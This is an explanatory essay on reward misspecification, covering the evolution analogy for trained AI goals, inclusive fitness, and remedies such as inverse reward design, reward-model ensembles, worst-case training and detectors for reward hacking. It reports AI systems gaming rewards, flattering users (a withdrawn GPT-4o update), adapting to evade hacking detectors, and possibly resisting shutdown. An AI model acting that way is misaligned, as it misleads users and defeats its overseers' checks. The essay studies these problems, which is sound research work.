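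A reward tuned to one environment can also work in another. To test this, Sorg and colleagues built two more grid worlds in which the agent's model was wrong about one spot. In the first, the agent could not tell two squares of a dark room apart, and in the second, a fan blew it away from the worm. An agent rewarded only for eating kept trying to get through. The best reward penalised places where the model's predictions failed, so the agent learned to walk round them. The researchers then swapped the rewards between the two worlds.

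| Worms eaten per 100 steps | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for eating only | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Reward tuned for the dark room | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Reward tuned for the fan | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| Best agent that avoids the difficult spot | 9.0 | 8.3 |

Each reward did almost as well in the other world as in its own, probably because the agent had the same weakness in both and there was always another route. If the only route to the worm had led through the dark room, the same penalty might have kept the agent from eating at all.

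## Does human evolution show that trained systems will not pursue their training objective?

Evolved rewards for food and sex can serve an animal's fitness well, but an animal guided by them wants food and sex, not descendants. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned about the risks of advanced AI, draw a lesson from this about training. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the success of their genes in leaving copies.
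2. Humans do not aim at this. For example, they use contraception although they know that it reduces their number of descendants.
3. So a system trained hard on an objective need not come to aim at that objective.

In an early essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines agents who care only about this kind of fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce, eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food, and give up sweets as soon as sweets became harmful. He argues that people are not like this because a mind able to reason so well about consequences is hard to build.

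In a passage quoted in Jacob Cannell's critical essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Soares says that apes eat because they are hungry and could not possibly reason about fitness. When humans gained that ability, they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says that a taste for sweet and fatty things led our ancestors to eat healthily, until people learned to make Oreos and Doritos. Better technology turned a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them into a large one, and Soares expects something similar to happen to the helpfulness of today's AI systems.

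The two men's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses the analogy in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes the chapter as a response to the natural hope that developers who keep selecting friendly models will end up with friendly models. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4*, the chapter also covers whether training would remove the wrong wants because they are a disadvantage. But a want is not a disadvantage during training if it produces the right behaviour throughout.

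### What fitness measures

An organism's direct fitness comes from its own offspring, and its indirect fitness comes from helping relatives to reproduce. Inclusive fitness combines the two, as van Hateren (2015), in *Extensive fitness and human cooperation*, explains. The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced the idea in the 1960s. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, he defined it as a weighted sum of the effects that an organism's behaviour has on reproductive success:

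$$\sum_j r_j\,b_j$$

Here *b*ⱼ is the change the behaviour makes to the number of offspring that individual *j* has, and *r*ⱼ is how closely *j* is related to the organism: 1 for the organism itself, ½ for a full sibling and ⅛ for a first cousin. Suppose a bird gives up raising one chick of its own and helps its sister raise three more than she otherwise would. The sum is −1 + ½ × 3 = 0.5, so selection can favour helping.

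Biologists seldom use Yudkowsky's phrase "inclusive genetic fitness". A commenter in the online discussion *are humans misaligned with evolution* points out that inclusive fitness is a property of individuals, whereas genes have frequencies, and that the phrase is a non-standard name for the gene-centred view. The difference matters for judging whether humans have been a success.

### Is fitness a target or a measurement?

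An example from moth breeding can illustrate why some people object to the argument's first step. Suppose a breeder has 100 moths and prefers pale ones. Each moth carries two copies of a colour gene, which comes in a light and a dark version. The breeder lets all the light moths, three-quarters of the intermediate moths and half of the dark moths breed, and each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene.

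| Moths | Number | Number that breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (two light copies) | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| Intermediate (one of each) | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Dark (two dark copies) | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The moths began with 120 light copies and 80 dark ones, so the fitness of the light version is 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45, and that of the dark version is 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5. The breeder was optimising for pale moths, and these two numbers measure how strongly that favoured the light version. It would be odd to say that the breeder was optimising for fitness. The calculation would be identical if birds ate the more visible moths and left the same survivors.

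On this view, selection has no single target. Most peppered moths in England were light until soot darkened the cities and dark moths spread. When the air became cleaner, the light ones returned. In humans, selection favoured people who cared for their children, felt jealous in some circumstances and enjoyed sex. People still do all of these things, so they seem to have the aims that selection favoured.

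The reply is that survival and reproduction explain the moths' colours in all three episodes, so the colours were not random. No single colour explains all three. Similarly, a program that learns Go by playing against copies of itself may at first be rewarded for a tactic that beats weak opponents and later lose with it, but we still say that its objective is to win. The analogy is not exact, because the Go program receives the same signal after every win, while an animal never receives a signal of its fitness.

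*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* (2026) extends the objection to AI. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, adjusts a network's numbers step by step in whichever direction improves the score. A model trained this way learns behaviour suited to the situations it met in training, and according to the essay, there is no reason why it should also learn to maximise reward everywhere. If so, people's indifference to fitness corresponds to a model's indifference to its reward signal, which many designers would welcome because they want the model to do the task.

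### Do organisms maximise fitness?

Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. Suppose some bushes in a thicket evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. A trunk takes energy that could have gone into fruit, but it also steals light. With invented numbers of surviving offspring:

| Share of trees | Offspring per bush | Offspring per tree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 10 | 12 | 10 |
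| Half | 6.5 | 9 | 7.8 |
| Almost all | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Trees do better than bushes in every row, so they take over, and the average plant ends up with 6 offspring instead of 10. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because a trait's fitness depends on how common it is. It can also produce cycles. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote kill their rivals, but once every survivor is immune, making the toxin wastes energy. After the toxin disappears, the antidote is useless and disappears too, which makes the toxin useful again.

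Cases like these are one reason biologists are divided. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, reports that population geneticists tend to doubt that selection maximises fitness, while biologists in other fields widely hold that organisms behave as if trying to maximise it.

Alan Grafen is the best-known defender of the second view. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) accept that nobody has established the principle in a fully general model, and that other quantities, such as offspring number, predict changes in gene frequency in a wider range of models. They defend inclusive fitness because they think the study of social behaviour would be more or less impossible without it. Grafen's "formal Darwinism" project tries to supply the missing mathematics. One of its papers, *Defining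 fitness in an uncertain world*, covers fluctuating populations and environments but leaves the link to maximisation for later work. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* argues that critics had tested the wrong quantity, and that a version of inclusive fitness closer to Hamilton's own words is maximised at equilibrium if organisms can mix strategies at random.

Recent papers by Fromhage and colleagues argue that inclusive fitness fails to predict how organisms behave and cannot explain the sterile workers of termite colonies. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (2026) responds to these papers and calls the "as if" principle an extremely useful approximation.

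In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), the philosopher Samir Okasha considers whether an organism's goals are objective facts, a product of our habit of seeing minds everywhere, or a useful heuristic. According to a review of his 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his main condition for treating something as an agent is "unity of purpose", which means that its traits must serve one overall goal. Organisms usually meet this condition, with fitness as the goal, but genes and groups generally do not.

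These biologists and philosophers need not claim that an animal thinks about fitness. The bird that helps its sister may simply feel drawn to begging chicks. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* separates two uses of "fitness" that the evolution argument tends to conflate. Fitness can describe how traits spread through a population, or it can be the goal that explains why an organism's parts fit together as they do. Only the second use resembles a designer's objective, and it is the more disputed. The argument can work without the second use, because its first step requires only a process that kept some traits and discarded others according to their effect on reproduction, which nobody in this debate denies.

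### Are humans a success by evolution's measure?

Cannell accepts that selection had something like an objective and argues that humans did very well at it. He estimates that if a typical great ape species scores 1 for the number of copies of its genes, humans score above 10,000. He judges success by the species' score, and thinks a brain that reasoned only about fitness would probably have been a worse design. He also argues that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, archaeologists should have found the ruins of other intelligent species that died out, but they have found none.

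The absence of ruins is weak evidence, since we know of only one species that could have left any. Cannell himself notes that we would not be here to discuss this if our ancestors had stopped breeding.

Commenters on Cannell's essay also dispute the measure. Selection within a population favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total, just as trunks spread while the number of offspring fell. By that standard, the human population boom is irrelevant. What matters is whether people do what they can to make their own genes more common, and they plainly don't. Another commenter replied that a gene could then score perfectly by shrinking a population from a million to ten, as long as all ten carried it. Cannell answered that the exact measure doesn't matter, because humans are not a failure on any reasonable one.

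He seems right that the outcome has been good for human genes so far, but this doesn't show that people aim at it. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible could donate to sperm banks, and a few donors do have hundreds of children. Most men could learn this in minutes but have no interest in donating. Or suppose somebody offered to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that would spread your genes as widely as possible. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept at once. Soares's core claim is that people don't aim to spread their genes, which is compatible with their loving their children very much. In the late 1980s the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby also rejected the idea that people are fitness maximisers. They described people as having many separate adaptations, each suited to a particular problem such as finding food or a mate.

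Contraception is a weaker example than it looks. People limited their families long before modern methods existed, often by infanticide. Anthropologists reported in 1984 that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, had ended that way. Foragers, who have to carry small children from camp to camp, tend to want fewer of them than farmers, who can put them to work. So people have probably always weighed children against other things, and modern couples may be acting on the same evolved preferences in new circumstances. But infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception because it comes after a long, physically demanding and dangerous pregnancy. Cheap contraception made it much easier to act on the other preferences, which is Soares's point about technology.

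*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay from January 2026, objects to a different part of the second step. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people care about friendship, love and children, but hardly about genes. The essay replies that the gene that matters to selection is a unit of inheritance, not a molecule. An animal could easily carry several extra copies of its DNA in every cell, but this would not make it fitter, and human red blood cells have no nucleus. The essay argues that fitness means passing on traits, and that most people do want there to be future people like themselves.

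This is a good correction. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the pessimist says that people would happily abandon DNA if another format suited them better. By the essay's definition, descendants who kept their parents' traits in another format would still count as a success. But the correction does not resolve the case of the sperm donors, because their children inherit traits in the ordinary way.

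The essay also speculates that people more devoted to reproduction might never have built an industrial civilisation, and so might be fewer in number today. One reader objected that nobody could measure this, whereas we can count babies, and the count is "way better than chance but way worse than the optimum". The reader thought that whether to call this aligned was a matter of interpretation, but would probably call an AI with a similar relationship to its training signal misaligned. A designer would want to know how the AI fell short. Humans have kept their numbers up while spending most of their effort on other things, which would be fine for some objectives and terrible for others.

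### How training differs from selection

Even if humans do not aim at fitness, trained systems might differ from humans in important ways. Most importantly, training adjusts the network that will be used, while natural selection acts on genes. Genes guide the growth of a brain and determine what it finds rewarding, and the brain then learns for itself. If a brain adjusts itself only twice a second, it does so more than a billion times in a 20-year generation, while selection acts once. Most of what an individual learns is lost at death, except what others have picked up.

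*The Evolution Argument Sucks* concludes that natural selection faced a nearly impossible task. A genome would have to make an adult care about something highly abstract, whatever their upbringing. The equivalent in AI would be to choose a network's architecture and training settings and hope that these alone gave it the right goals, which no developer tries to do.

Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so none of them could value it more than their neighbours did, and selection cannot favour a trait that does not vary. Language models, by contrast, learn many human concepts from text. *Selective breeding as a better analogy* points out that Claude Opus 4.5 could give an excellent definition of inclusive fitness, or a sensible list of what people would want from a better dog. It accepts that a model may understand its developers' intentions without adopting them. The same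 understanding also lets a model form a detailed idea of what its grader rewards, so having the right concept removes one obstacle but does not determine which concept will guide the model.

The essay argues that breeding is a better comparison because designers also choose what a model encounters. People bred dogs for good behaviour in human homes, and over about ten thousand years dogs developed lower levels of stress hormones than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear, whereas gradient descent can adjust every number in a network after each batch of examples.

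The comparison with dog breeding is encouraging, but only up to a point. The essay suggests that superintelligent dogs might replace us with owners who played with them more. Breeding can produce dogs that are gentle at home, but that doesn't show what they would do with powers no dog has ever had.

Developers can stop to test a model and retrain it, and they can keep the same criterion throughout, whereas natural selection favoured light moths and then dark ones as conditions changed. These advantages are real but limited. AI Frontiers' summary notes that engineers understand even less about how a model's billions of numbers produce its behaviour than biologists do about DNA. They can therefore test what a model does more easily than what it is aiming at. A fixed criterion may also be a proxy, in which case training on it more consistently could make matters worse.

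### A human lifetime as the closer comparison

Several critics think learning during one person's life is a better comparison than evolution. A person's values develop under the influence of the brain's reward system, much as a model's behaviour develops under a reward function. The online exchange *one very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals* describes this parallel.

| | Humans | AI |
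|---|---|---|
| Slow outer process | Natural selection | The work of AI researchers |
| What it produces | A brain's layout and reward system | A network's design and reward function |
| Fast inner process | Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| Result | A person's values | Whatever the trained system pursues |

People's values differ both from what would maximise their inclusive fitness and from what would maximise the reward their own brains produce. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the most intense pleasure possible but killed someone they love, so they are not simply reward maximisers. But their values are seldom unrelated to what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs, for example, is unlikely to want a future without them. If trained systems resemble people in this way, training would produce a system that cared about things that had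 accompanied reward in training, but did not maximise its reward in every new situation.

This comparison has much more evidence behind it, because there are billions of people to study and only one human evolution. It also changes what the junk food example shows. A child who grows up with Doritos learns to like them, so her brain is being trained in the modern environment, whereas Soares presents the example as a mind trained in one environment and then moved to another. Because the child's reward system no longer tracks health in the modern environment, the example is evidence that a reward can be a bad proxy in a new environment, as the empty boxes and addictive drugs also suggested. It is much weaker evidence about whether a learner adopts the reward it is given.

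The brain is also an imperfect analogy for training. *Selective breeding as a better analogy* points out that people can't choose what their brains reward, and some people's brains reward cruelty, whereas developers can choose a model's rewards. It also notes that narrow training can change a language model's whole character, while recent rewards rarely change a person's character so broadly.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a related case in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), where AGI means AI with broadly human-level abilities. He expects developers to use automated searches, for instance to try many settings for a learning algorithm and keep the best. He doesn't think this supports the evolution analogy, because people would still have written most of the learning algorithm and could understand it. He also thinks the working system is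 likely to depend on an outer algorithm that adjusts an inner one, but he compares that to learning within a lifetime. This is a strong argument about how people will build such systems, but it leaves open what the trained network will pursue, because people can understand a learning algorithm without understanding the network it produces.

### From "can" to "will"

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that a process which selects by some criterion can produce a mind with other goals, but disputes the stronger claim that trained systems will end up with other goals. A simple calculation shows how much the two claims differ. Suppose we start by giving equal weight to three views of how often a mind's goals diverge from the criterion that shaped it, and then learn that human goals diverged.

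| How often goals diverge | Weight before | Weight after, if humans are a fair test | Weight after, if selection was bound to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always (95%) | 33% | 61% | 33% |
| Half the time (50%) | 33% | 32% | 33% |
| Rarely (10%) | 33% | 6% | 33% |

If humans are a fair test, they are strong evidence against the view that divergence is rare, but they barely help us choose between "nearly always" and "half the time". If selection could never have made people care about fitness, as the critics argue, then all three views predicted the same result and we have learned nothing about how often divergence happens. Humans are probably some evidence against the view that divergence is rare, but weaker evidence than a fair test would provide, because the critics' argument about missing concepts is strong but does not apply to every goal that selection might have given us.

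One reader thought the January essay had criticized an example and missed the argument, which the reader took to be that we cannot infer from a network's high score how it will behave in situations unlike its training. Evolution is one illustration, and the boat whose targets all lay on the way to the finish is an equally good one. This version of the argument avoids most of the objections to the evolution analogy, but it supports only the weak conclusion, because not knowing what a system pursues is no reason to expect it to pursue the wrong thing.

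In *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist predicts that the first superintelligence's goals will "bear no resemblance" to the objective used to train it. The optimist replies that developers constantly train systems to do very specific tasks, and the systems do them. That is true, and it makes "no resemblance" hard to defend as a description of behaviour, but good performance on familiar tasks does not show what a system cares about.

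The January essay argues that direct evidence should now replace the analogy to evolution. Knowing that most wars kill fewer than a million people helps in predicting the next war, but it would be absurd to estimate a particular war's casualties that way when battlefield reports are available. In 2005, evolution may have been among the best evidence anyone had about trained minds. Researchers can now get direct evidence from experiments, such as those on whether models side with their grader, though the results so far differ between models.

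## Can several proxies, uncertainty or later revision make an objective safer?

Experiments on a trained system can reveal a flawed objective only after the system has been trained on it. Designers who expect flaws can limit the damage by stopping training early or keeping the system close to its starting behaviour, but neither step corrects the reward. They can also make the system treat its reward as uncertain, score the system with several proxies, or replace the proxy as circumstances change.

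### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the settings the designer had in mind, not as a definition of the goal in every setting. In their example, the designer expects the robot to meet only grass and dirt on the way to a target, but the robot later meets lava.

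In their model, the goal is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares the robot crosses. The designer writes a proxy with weights *w̃*. Designers make mistakes, but they are more likely to write a proxy that produces good behaviour in the training setting. The probability that the true weights are *w* is then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w)\ \propto\ \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

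Here *φ̃* is the average amount of each feature the robot collects in training when it follows the proxy, so *w*·*φ̃* is how good that behaviour would be if *w* were the true goal. *P*(*w*) is how plausible *w* was beforehand, and β is how reliable the designer is. *Z*(*w*) adds up the same exponential for every proxy the designer could have written. It prevents a goal from seeming more likely merely because any proxy would have served it well.

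Suppose the training map offers a path of six dirt squares or a short cut across four grass squares, and each step subtracts 1 from the reward. The designer could have written a proxy that led to the short cut, but chose one that leads to the dirt path. If the designer dislikes grass enough to subtract another 1 for each grass square, the dirt path is worth −6 and the short cut −8. If the designer doesn't mind grass, the dirt path is still worth −6 but the short cut is worth −4. If β is 1 and the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the formula gives an 88 per cent chance that the designer dislikes grass.

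The proxy provides no such evidence about lava because the training map contained no lava. Every possible weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there, so the robot's beliefs about lava do not change. Suppose the robot can now reach the target in four steps, two of them across lava, or walk round the lava in eight steps on dirt.

| True value of a lava square | Straight across | Around |
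|---|---|---|
| −10 | −24 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | 16 | −8 |
| Average of the three | −4 | −8 |
| Worst of the three | −24 | −8 |

If a robot's proxy has no penalty for lava and the robot follows it literally, it goes straight across the lava. A robot that considers that lava could be good, bad or neutral but maximises the average reward does the same, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample plausible reward weights and plan for the worst of them, which makes it go around the lava.

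In the table, the detour saves 16 if the strange squares are dangerous, but wastes 4 if they are harmless and 24 if they are valuable. The researchers acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. Worst-case planning also depends on what the robot compares its options with. If it compares them with staying where it is, it tends not to move when it is very unsure.

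In simulated grid worlds, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, with one classifying it as the target and the other as grass. The robot had no way to determine which sensor the designer meant it to use, so it went to a target that both sensors identified.

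In a harder test, the robot received 50 raw measurements for each square and no label for lava. The method still worked, but it did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The experiments assumed that the goal was a weighted sum of the available features and that designers' mistakes were random. If designers consistently overlook the same thing, the robot may be confident about the wrong goal.

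### Several reward models

A designer can also train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. Suppose three models each score the same three answers on a 10-point scale.

| Answer | Real quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but plain | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Invented citation | 2 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4.7 | 2 |
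| Flattering but wrong | 3 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8.3 | 8 |

A language model trained on Model 1 alone would learn to invent citations. Using the average or the lowest of the three scores corrects this, because the other two models do not share the mistake. But all three overrate flattery, so the flattering answer wins however the designer combines their scores. Reward models trained on the same people's ratings are likely to share such errors, and adding a fourth such model would not help.

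Manheim (2023) makes the same point about schools in *Building less-flawed metrics*. Testing pupils in more subjects does not prevent cheating if they can cheat on every test. Neth adds that even a large set of proxies can miss something important if nobody can measure it.

In an experiment in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, training a language model on an ensemble of reward models raised its score only slightly, from 15.97 to 16.12, while a penalty for moving away from the base policy raised it to 16.51. These scores came from a larger reward model, which may share the ensemble's errors.

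### Training against the worst plausible reward

The same paper, from April 2026, considers every reward that has a given correlation *r* with the proxy under the base policy. It trains the agent to do as well as possible under the least favourable of them. Suppose the designer has rescaled the proxy and the true reward so that, under the base policy, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the true reward is in the set, a policy improves on the base policy by at least

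$$r\,G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D-G^2}$$

*G* is the policy's average proxy score. *D* measures how much the policy's behaviour differs from the base policy's, calculated as the average squared proportional change in how often it takes each action in each situation. *D* is at least *G*², because raising the proxy score requires some change in behaviour. The excess, *D* − *G*², comes from changes not needed to raise the proxy score, and these changes cause the losses under the least favourable reward.

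For example, suppose *r* is 0.4 and two policies both have a proxy score of 2, but *D* is 4.25 for the first and 8 for the second. The first policy improves on the base policy by at least 0.34, while the second could be worse than the base policy by as much as 1.03. When a policy does things the base policy never does, the worst case has no limit, because the correlation provides no evidence about those actions.

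The researchers tested this on the five tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues had used to study correlated proxies. The table compares the resulting true reward with that of the earlier method, which adds a simpler penalty for moving away from the base policy. The figures come from new runs and are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Task | Base policy | Simpler penalty | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
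| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

Worst-case training beat the base policy on every task. The simpler penalty fell below the base policy on the pandemic task but did better on three others. The comparison somewhat favours the simpler penalty, because its developers tuned its strength using the true reward, which a designer would not have. For worst-case training, *r* was chosen using the worst-case score instead.

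The results depend heavily on the choice of *r*. On the tomato task, values from 0.2 to 0.6 beat the base policy, but 0.1 and all values from 0.7 to 0.9 earned about 1 or less. In traffic, only two of the eight values from 0.1 to 0.8 beat it (0.3 and 0.4). A very low *r* should have kept the agent close to the base policy, so its poor results are probably due to training difficulties as well as the choice of *r*.

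The guarantee was also weaker in practice than in theory. Copying the base policy gives a worst-case score of 0, but the policies in the last column had worst-case scores below 0 on all five tasks, from −0.1 for the language model to −268 for traffic. These were still better than the worst-case scores of policies trained with the simpler penalty, which scored about −19,600 in traffic. The true reward improved on all five tasks, but the method did not guarantee an improvement on any of them.

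A second version rules out many implausible rewards by considering only weighted sums of features the designer has listed. Its worst-case scores were positive (0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic) but fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the researchers also considered the true reward's features. The method does not account for a feature the designer left out, which in the pandemic task was the political cost of restrictions.

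### Changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed how changing the proxy can keep the features it omits from falling to their minimum. Their method uses each feature's sensitivity, which is how much the goal gains for each unit of the budget spent on that feature:

$$\text{sensitivity of } i = \frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

*U* is the goal, *C* is the use of resources and *sᵢ* is the level of feature *i*. In the content feed example, the goal is the sum of four features and the budget limits the sum of their squares, so the sensitivity is 1/(2*sᵢ*). Revenue starts at 1 and has a sensitivity of 0.5, while community well-being starts at 7 and has a sensitivity of 0.07.

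In the strongest version of the method, the designer puts only the most sensitive and the least sensitive feature in the proxy, and the system holds everything else constant. Once the system has traded one feature off against the other, the designer chooses a new pair. The steps below show how this would work for the feed, starting from the same values as before.

| Features in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Goal |
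|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 17 |
| Revenue and well-being | 5.24 | 3 | 6 | 5.24 | 19.49 |
| Quality and diversity | 5.24 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 19.97 |
| Revenue and quality | 5 | 5 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 19.99 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The fixed proxy of revenue and quality ended at 14.14. The changing proxy reached the best possible result, although it never included more than two features at once.

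In a weaker version, the system doesn't have to hold anything constant, but the designer puts the most sensitive features in the proxy and revises the choice often. Each small step then advances the goal, as long as the system gives up other features only when this helps raise the proxy. Without that condition, the system could destroy a great deal of well-being for a negligible gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not interfere when they change the proxy.

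Neth objects that the strong version requires the designer to measure every feature, and to measure the goal itself in order to calculate the sensitivities. Designers use proxies because they cannot make these measurements. In the feed, even the first step needs a measure of community well-being. The system also has to hold constant features that nobody may be able to monitor.

This is a strong objection to using the method in practice, but a weaker one to the idea of revising a proxy, because people can sometimes tell what has been neglected without measuring it precisely. The English eye hospital, for example, could see without a formula that follow-up appointments mattered more once it had begun to cancel them.

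Neth's less demanding proposal is to use the best available proxy until things get worse, then stop and look for a better one. The designer needs to know only whether the goal is improving or declining. This does not guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement on the starting point, since the decline could begin at once.

OpenAI did roughly this when it withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o. The harm appeared quickly and was easy to connect with the update. Harm is often slower to appear and harder to trace, because a proxy's effects may be delayed or something unrelated may have caused the decline. A public body may also have legal or institutional reasons to keep a failing target, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Still, Neth thinks making a system accept shutdown is probably easier than finding the best proxy for every situation.

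A designer also can't avoid proxies by requiring only that an AI system have consistent preferences. Neth points out that a system could satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still kill everyone. To be safe, it would also need to learn what people prefer, which seems no easier than constructing a good proxy.

### From measuring people to training models

Manheim's advice is mainly for institutions that measure people, and much of it is meant to make gaming harder to plan. For example, an exam board keeps the questions secret. An employer can choose some of the measures after the work is done, or give them random weights. But secrecy and random weights can seem unfair, and choosing measures afterwards delays feedback and lets managers favour whoever they like.

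The fairness objection to these methods doesn't apply to a model in training, but some of them are also less useful there. Manheim notes that secrecy becomes less effective as people receive rewards and work out what earns them. Reinforcement learning is designed to adjust the model after each batch of scored attempts, so the model can learn to exploit a scoring rule it has never seen. Secrecy is more useful for a test that developers keep out of training, but even that test becomes less informative if they repeatedly use its results to choose models.

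Random weights can deter gaming by people who dislike risk or cannot plan for every formula, but ordinary training maximises the average reward. Suppose a coin toss sets the weights on accuracy and length to either 0.2 and 0.8 or 0.8 and 0.2. A model that cannot see the toss has the same objective as with fixed weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so padding its answers raises its average reward by just as much. Varying the weights between separate training runs could still be useful, because developers could compare the resulting models.

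Choosing the measure after the work is done deters people from gaming it because they can anticipate that choice. A model that has only learned habits can't, so for its developers, choosing the measure afterwards amounts to revising the reward between training runs. A model that reasons about its grader might respond to the uncertainty by doing what the user asked, but it might also predict incorrectly what the grader will reward.

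Diversification works in much the same way for people and models, by giving weight to something that previously had none. If a school's rating is half reading and half arithmetic, art and science don't affect it. Manheim suggests that even a crude measure, such as hours spent on art, would reduce the pressure to drop those lessons. Adding a rough measure of diversity or well-being to a feed's objective could similarly reduce the pressure to sacrifice those qualities, although the system might then find an easy way to raise that measure too.

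### Testing the measure and watching for gaming

Manheim also recommends "pre-gaming", which means imagining, before introducing a measure, how people could exploit it. Developers can do this for a reward model by searching for bad answers that score well, as Kwa and colleagues did. This tests the reward model directly, but if the search finds nothing, it may only have been weaker than the later training.

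Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested a different safeguard, monitoring agents for signs of reward hacking. They ran 15,247 training episodes with five algorithms in 15 environments, including video games, simulated robots and three environments designed to provoke reward hacking. They used six detectors to flag signs such as unusual sequences of actions, implausibly high scores, or a proxy that had stopped tracking the true reward.

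Experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes by hand. On these, the system detected 81.7 per cent of hacking cases, and 78.4 per cent of its alarms were correct. A larger share of its alarms would be false where hacking is rarer. If a tenth of the labelled episodes involved hacking, the same error rates would make about three in four alarms false in a setting where only one episode in 100 did.

Two of the detectors compare the proxy with the true reward. Shihab and colleagues could make this comparison because experts had agreed on a true objective for each environment. A designer who could calculate the true reward this easily could often train on it instead of the proxy. The other detectors need only examples of normal behaviour, but they may miss gaming that looks normal.

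The researchers' countermeasures reduced hacking by up to 54.6 per cent in controlled tests but lowered performance by 9.1 per cent. They expect smaller benefits in practice, partly because agents can adapt to the detectors. If developers penalise every episode that a detector flags, the detector becomes part of the objective, and training may favour hacking that it misses.

### What each remedy requires

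| Remedy | What the designer must know or observe | Errors it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The settings for which they wrote the reward, and the features that might matter | Goals outside the list of candidates, and consistent mistakes by designers |
| Ensemble of reward models | Scores from models whose errors differ | Errors that all the models share |
| Worst-case training | The base policy's behaviour, and roughly how well the proxy tracks the goal under it | A badly chosen correlation, or a relevant feature missing from a restricted list |
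| Updating the proxy | Which features matter most now; for the best result, every feature and the goal | Neglect of features that nobody can measure |
| Stopping when results worsen | Whether the goal is declining, and why | Delayed or unnoticed harm |
| Diversified measures | At least a rough measure of each neglected aim | Tricks that raise all the measures together |
| Monitoring for gaming | Examples of normal behaviour and, for some detectors, the true reward | Gaming that looks normal |

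Designers can use some of these remedies to decide what to observe next. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that a robot unsure about lava would do better to ask its designer than to always walk around the lava. Worst-case training can also show where a policy is most vulnerable. In the traffic task, when the researchers considered only the listed features, the least favourable reward for the policy trained against the full set put nearly all its weight on the gap between cars. It would make sense for the designers to check that gap first, but the result could not have alerted them to the real goal, commuting time, because it was not on the list.
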